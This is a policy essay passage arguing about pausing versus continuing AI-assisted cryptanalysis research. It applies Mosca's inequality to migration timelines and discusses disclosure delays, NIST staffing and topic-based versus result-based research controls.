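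The pause also stops defensive research. Altman explained on the podcast that people who design a new encryption method have to look for attacks on it, and that those attacks may also work on older methods. Much of the world is now moving to standards based on lattices, and lattice problems were among the subjects that Chen told OpenAI's staff to avoid. SIKE's underlying design survived eleven years of study before a program broke the smallest version in about an hour. If ML-KEM has a comparable weakness, the best time to find it is before everyone has adopted the standard. One of Reuters' sources complained that American companies are at a virtual standstill just when attention is on possible weaknesses in older systems.

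The cryptographer Matt Blaze defended Anthropic on these grounds on the day it published its lattice results. Blaze (2026) criticised the AI industry in general but wrote that "we can't declare a moratorium on breaking ciphers", because cryptography improves through inconvenient discoveries. His own career supports the argument. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while the government kept copies of the keys. Each chip sent a block of data that let officials find its key, together with a 16-bit checksum to stop users from faking the block. Blaze found that a user could generate random blocks until one passed the check, which took about 65,000 tries on average. The user could then make calls with the government-approved encryption that officials could not decrypt. The administration eventually abandoned the scheme, mainly because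 companies and security researchers opposed it.

Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that outside researchers find flaws that the government's own experts miss, and uses the Clipper chip as his example. Castro works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that technology companies help to fund. He wants the government to preserve open research and responsible disclosure, and warns that limits on research would leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed.

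Shafi Goldwasser, who helped to define secure encryption in 1982, distinguishes caution about disclosure from slowing down discovery itself, which she opposes. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomes closer coordination between the companies and the security agencies, and accepts that researchers may need to delay an announcement while others assess the danger and prepare a remedy. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in a confident and active field. Her distinction is still useful, because most of the benefits that supporters of control want come from delaying publication and guarding the results, and neither requires researchers to stop working.

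### Testing the arguments with Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, proposed a simple test for when to prepare for quantum computers. It works for any attack that people can see coming. Let *x* be the time for which data must stay secret, *y* the time it will take to replace the old encryption, and *z* the time until an adversary has an attack. Some secrets will get out if

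*x* + *y* > *z*.

The last message sent under the old system goes out at time *y* and has to stay secret until *x* + *y*. If the attack arrives before then, an eavesdropper who stored the message can read it while it still matters. A message sent at time *t* is at risk if *t* + *x* is later than *z*, so the messages at risk are those sent between *z* − *x* and *y*, a period of length *x* + *y* − *z*. If *z* is smaller than *x*, this period started in the past and includes traffic that adversaries may already have recorded.

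The table applies the test to three kinds of data, with all times in months. Suppose defenders start replacing their encryption on the day an American company finds an attack, and let *z* be the company's lead over a foreign rival. The leads of 3 and 12 months are the lowest and highest of the estimates above. The lead of 180 months is about how long IBM and the NSA knew of differential cryptanalysis before academics published it. The secrecy periods are invented, but the migration times are close to real plans, which allow about six months for Anthropic and OpenAI and about four years for key exchange on the most important US federal systems.

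| Data | *x* | *y* | At risk with a 3-month lead | At risk with a 12-month lead | At risk with a 180-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time login codes | 0 | 6 | 3 months of traffic | None | None |
| A company's product plans | 24 | 6 | 27 months | 18 months | None |
| A government agency's files | 120 | 48 | 165 months | 156 months | None |

A 15-year lead would protect everything in the table, which helps explain why secrecy seemed so attractive in 1975. The leads people now estimate are too short to protect the agency. Even a 12-month lead leaves 13 years of its traffic at risk, and it has already sent most of that traffic. The length of the lead matters most for data that loses its value quickly, such as login codes. It also matters for digital signatures, because a forger cannot change the past and *x* is effectively zero.

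The timetable is already tight. If Anthropic made its discovery in October, as the *New York Times* reported, a rival 90 days behind would have comparable models in January 2027. Chrome will not stop trusting the old certificate authority keys until March. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of the year, although they plan to convert the critical ones sooner.

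A pause does not slow a rival's own research. If the rival needs 12 months to find an attack, it will have one in 12 months whether or not the American companies keep working. The pause increases *z* only by leaving the rival no American attack to steal or learn about from a leak. Suppose spies have a one-in-four chance of stealing an attack as soon as an American company finds it. With a 12-month lead, continued research gives an average *z* of 9 months, so a pause gains 3 months. With a 3-month lead, it gains only about three weeks.

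Continued research may also shorten *y*, because it shows defenders which systems are weakest and gives the owners of those systems a reason to hurry. In Mosca's inequality, taking a month off *y* protects as much traffic as adding a month to *z*. If further research would speed up migration by two months, a pause would leave defenders one month better off with the 12-month lead and about five weeks worse off with the 3-month lead. Pausing and continuing protect equally well when the lead is eight months, in the middle of the published guesses.

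The odds of theft and the two months are assumptions, and other values could easily reverse the result. But the calculation shows that the case for a pause depends on a long lead, a high risk of theft and little benefit to defenders from further research. The case is also weaker because a pause would not protect records from the attacks the companies have already found. And as Mowshowitz points out, the companies are still training better models, so a spy who stole one could use it to find the attacks its owner had agreed not to look for. When the companies resumed work, they might also find several weaknesses at once and have no time to deal with them one by one.

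The best reason for a short pause is that little would be lost. It might be worth losing a few weeks of research so that officials and companies can tighten security and agree on how to handle new findings. But Anthropic's pause has already lasted nearly two months, which is a large part of the lead by the shortest estimate.

### Narrower options

A government that accepts Goldwasser's distinction would let the research continue and control the release of dangerous results. A company that found an attack could immediately tell NIST, browser and chip makers, and allied governments, then agree on a date to publish the method. Infineon had eight months between the private warning about its faulty RSA keys and the public announcement. An attack on a standard used everywhere would justify a longer delay, but users would still know that the delay would end.

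Officials would also have to decide what to reveal while everyone waits. The December 2026 announcements revealed that something was wrong but not what. Bitcoin, which relies on a 256-bit elliptic curve, lost a lot of its value, and Google and Mozilla brought forward their own changes. Hasty changes can bring down important systems, and Soghoian worries that panic will lead to a rushed version of the Y2K upgrade, without its years of planning and testing.

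The companies could reduce the confusion by naming the affected methods and estimating the resources an attack would need. This would give attackers a hint, and someone reached similar results on HAWK within days of Anthropic's announcement. But most experts have already guessed that the weakness concerns 256-bit curves, so attackers would learn little from confirmation. The companies could also prove their claim without explaining their method, by publishing the private key for a challenge curve that nobody else can break. Anyone could check the key with a single multiplication on the curve.

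A delay needs a firm end date and someone independent to decide on extensions. The NSA's proposed first look has neither, as far as anyone has reported. The agency would learn of an attack before the people at risk from it did, and could use the attack in the meantime. The voluntary review scheme of 1981 offers a better model for settling disputes, because the NSA's director chose only a minority of its appeals committee.

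Independent cryptographers could tell the public how worried to be, as the Cryptography Incident Review Group did for Anthropic's lattice papers. Nobody has published a similar assessment of the undisclosed weaknesses. Soghoian understands that those who know the details have promised to keep them secret and risk losing access if they speak out. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and to have NIST rather than the NSA speak for it publicly. Briefed experts could keep the method secret but publish their assessment of the danger. They would need to see the attack itself. Otherwise they would have to rely on the government's account, just as the committee that set up the 1981 scheme had to take the NSA's word for how dangerous publication was.

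The most reliable option is to pay for faster migration. It reduces *y*, so it helps whether the rival is three months or ten years behind, and also protects against quantum computers. The White House estimated in 2024 that moving federal civilian systems to post-quantum methods would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, which is less than two years of DARPA's budget. A faster move would presumably cost more each year. Smaller hospitals, local governments and the volunteers who maintain free encryption software would also need help.

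NIST would have to guide this work, and it is struggling to keep its advice up to date. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out its plan for replacing the older methods. NIST published the plan on 27 October (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). Just over five weeks later, it said it was urgent to reconsider how long the old methods would remain adequate. One of the plan's five authors had already left the institute. One departure proves little, but after the Dual_EC_DRBG affair a panel of outside experts told NIST to hire more cryptographers, and NIST now has to judge discoveries that AI systems produce in days. More staff would also make NIST less dependent on the NSA's judgement.

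None of these options can protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. A pause cannot do much for them either, unless it keeps the adversary from obtaining the attack until the messages no longer matter.

### Can controls stop at cryptanalysis?

OpenAI's instructions to its staff show how easily a restriction on codebreaking can become a restriction on mathematics. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes The Information's list of the fields Chen warned researchers about: integer factorisation, discrete logarithms, lattice problems and Boolean satisfiability. Each of these covers far more than attacks on encryption. However, Chen made the list in a hurry for his own company, and it may not be permanent.

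Boolean satisfiability, for example, is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false can meet a list of conditions. Engineers use programs that solve such problems to check chip designs and plan timetables, and mathematicians use them to prove theorems. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used one to prove that however the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 are coloured red and blue, all three numbers in some Pythagorean triple (such as 3, 4 and 5) will have the same colour. The result has no known use in codebreaking.

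Harmful and harmless research are even harder to separate in the study of lattices. In 1982 Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász, who wanted to factor polynomials, published a fast way to find fairly short vectors in a lattice. Cryptographers soon used the method to break several early public-key systems. In 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele used it to disprove the Mertens conjecture, a nineteenth-century claim about how whole numbers split into primes. To prevent the attacks, a reviewer would have had to block the method, which would also have kept it from number theorists.

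A rule based on results would interfere much less than one based on topics. It might cover only methods that break a key size in current use in fewer than, say, 2⁸⁰ steps, which a rich state could manage. Under such a rule, Ernst Kani could have published his theorem on abelian surfaces in 1997 without permission. Almost every other number theorist could also publish freely, because theorems rarely come with a method of attack. Current export rules similarly control encryption products above a certain strength but exempt published mathematics.

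AI could make such a line hard to maintain. It took 25 years to turn Kani's theorem into an attack, but Mythos Preview needed about 60 hours to find and develop its attack on HAWK. If a strong model can turn a new theorem into a working attack within days, a rule that covers only the attack would delay it only by days. Officials would then want to review theorems too, and later the research that might lead to them. Companies would probably go further than the rules required, because nobody can know at the start of a project whether it will produce an attack, and their lawyers would prefer to avoid the legal risk.

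Some people want controls that extend beyond cryptography. Evan Miyazono, whom Mowshowitz quotes, would like the government to require clearances for all research that makes AI more capable. Mowshowitz himself argues that the only way to hold off attacks for more than a year or so is to slow down AI as a whole. His reasoning is consistent, because general progress in AI makes every kind of mathematics easier, including codebreaking. The same progress would make a control on cryptanalysis alone steadily less effective, which would give its supporters a continuing argument for widening it.

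Legislators could limit this pressure by naming the systems that a control protects and setting an expiry date. For example, a rule to protect 256-bit elliptic curves could end when browsers, banks and government agencies have stopped using them, with an independent review of any old traffic that still contains secrets. A general restriction on factorisation, lattices and satisfiability has no natural end date. The new standards are based on lattices, so the restriction would have to stay in force for as long as those standards were in use.
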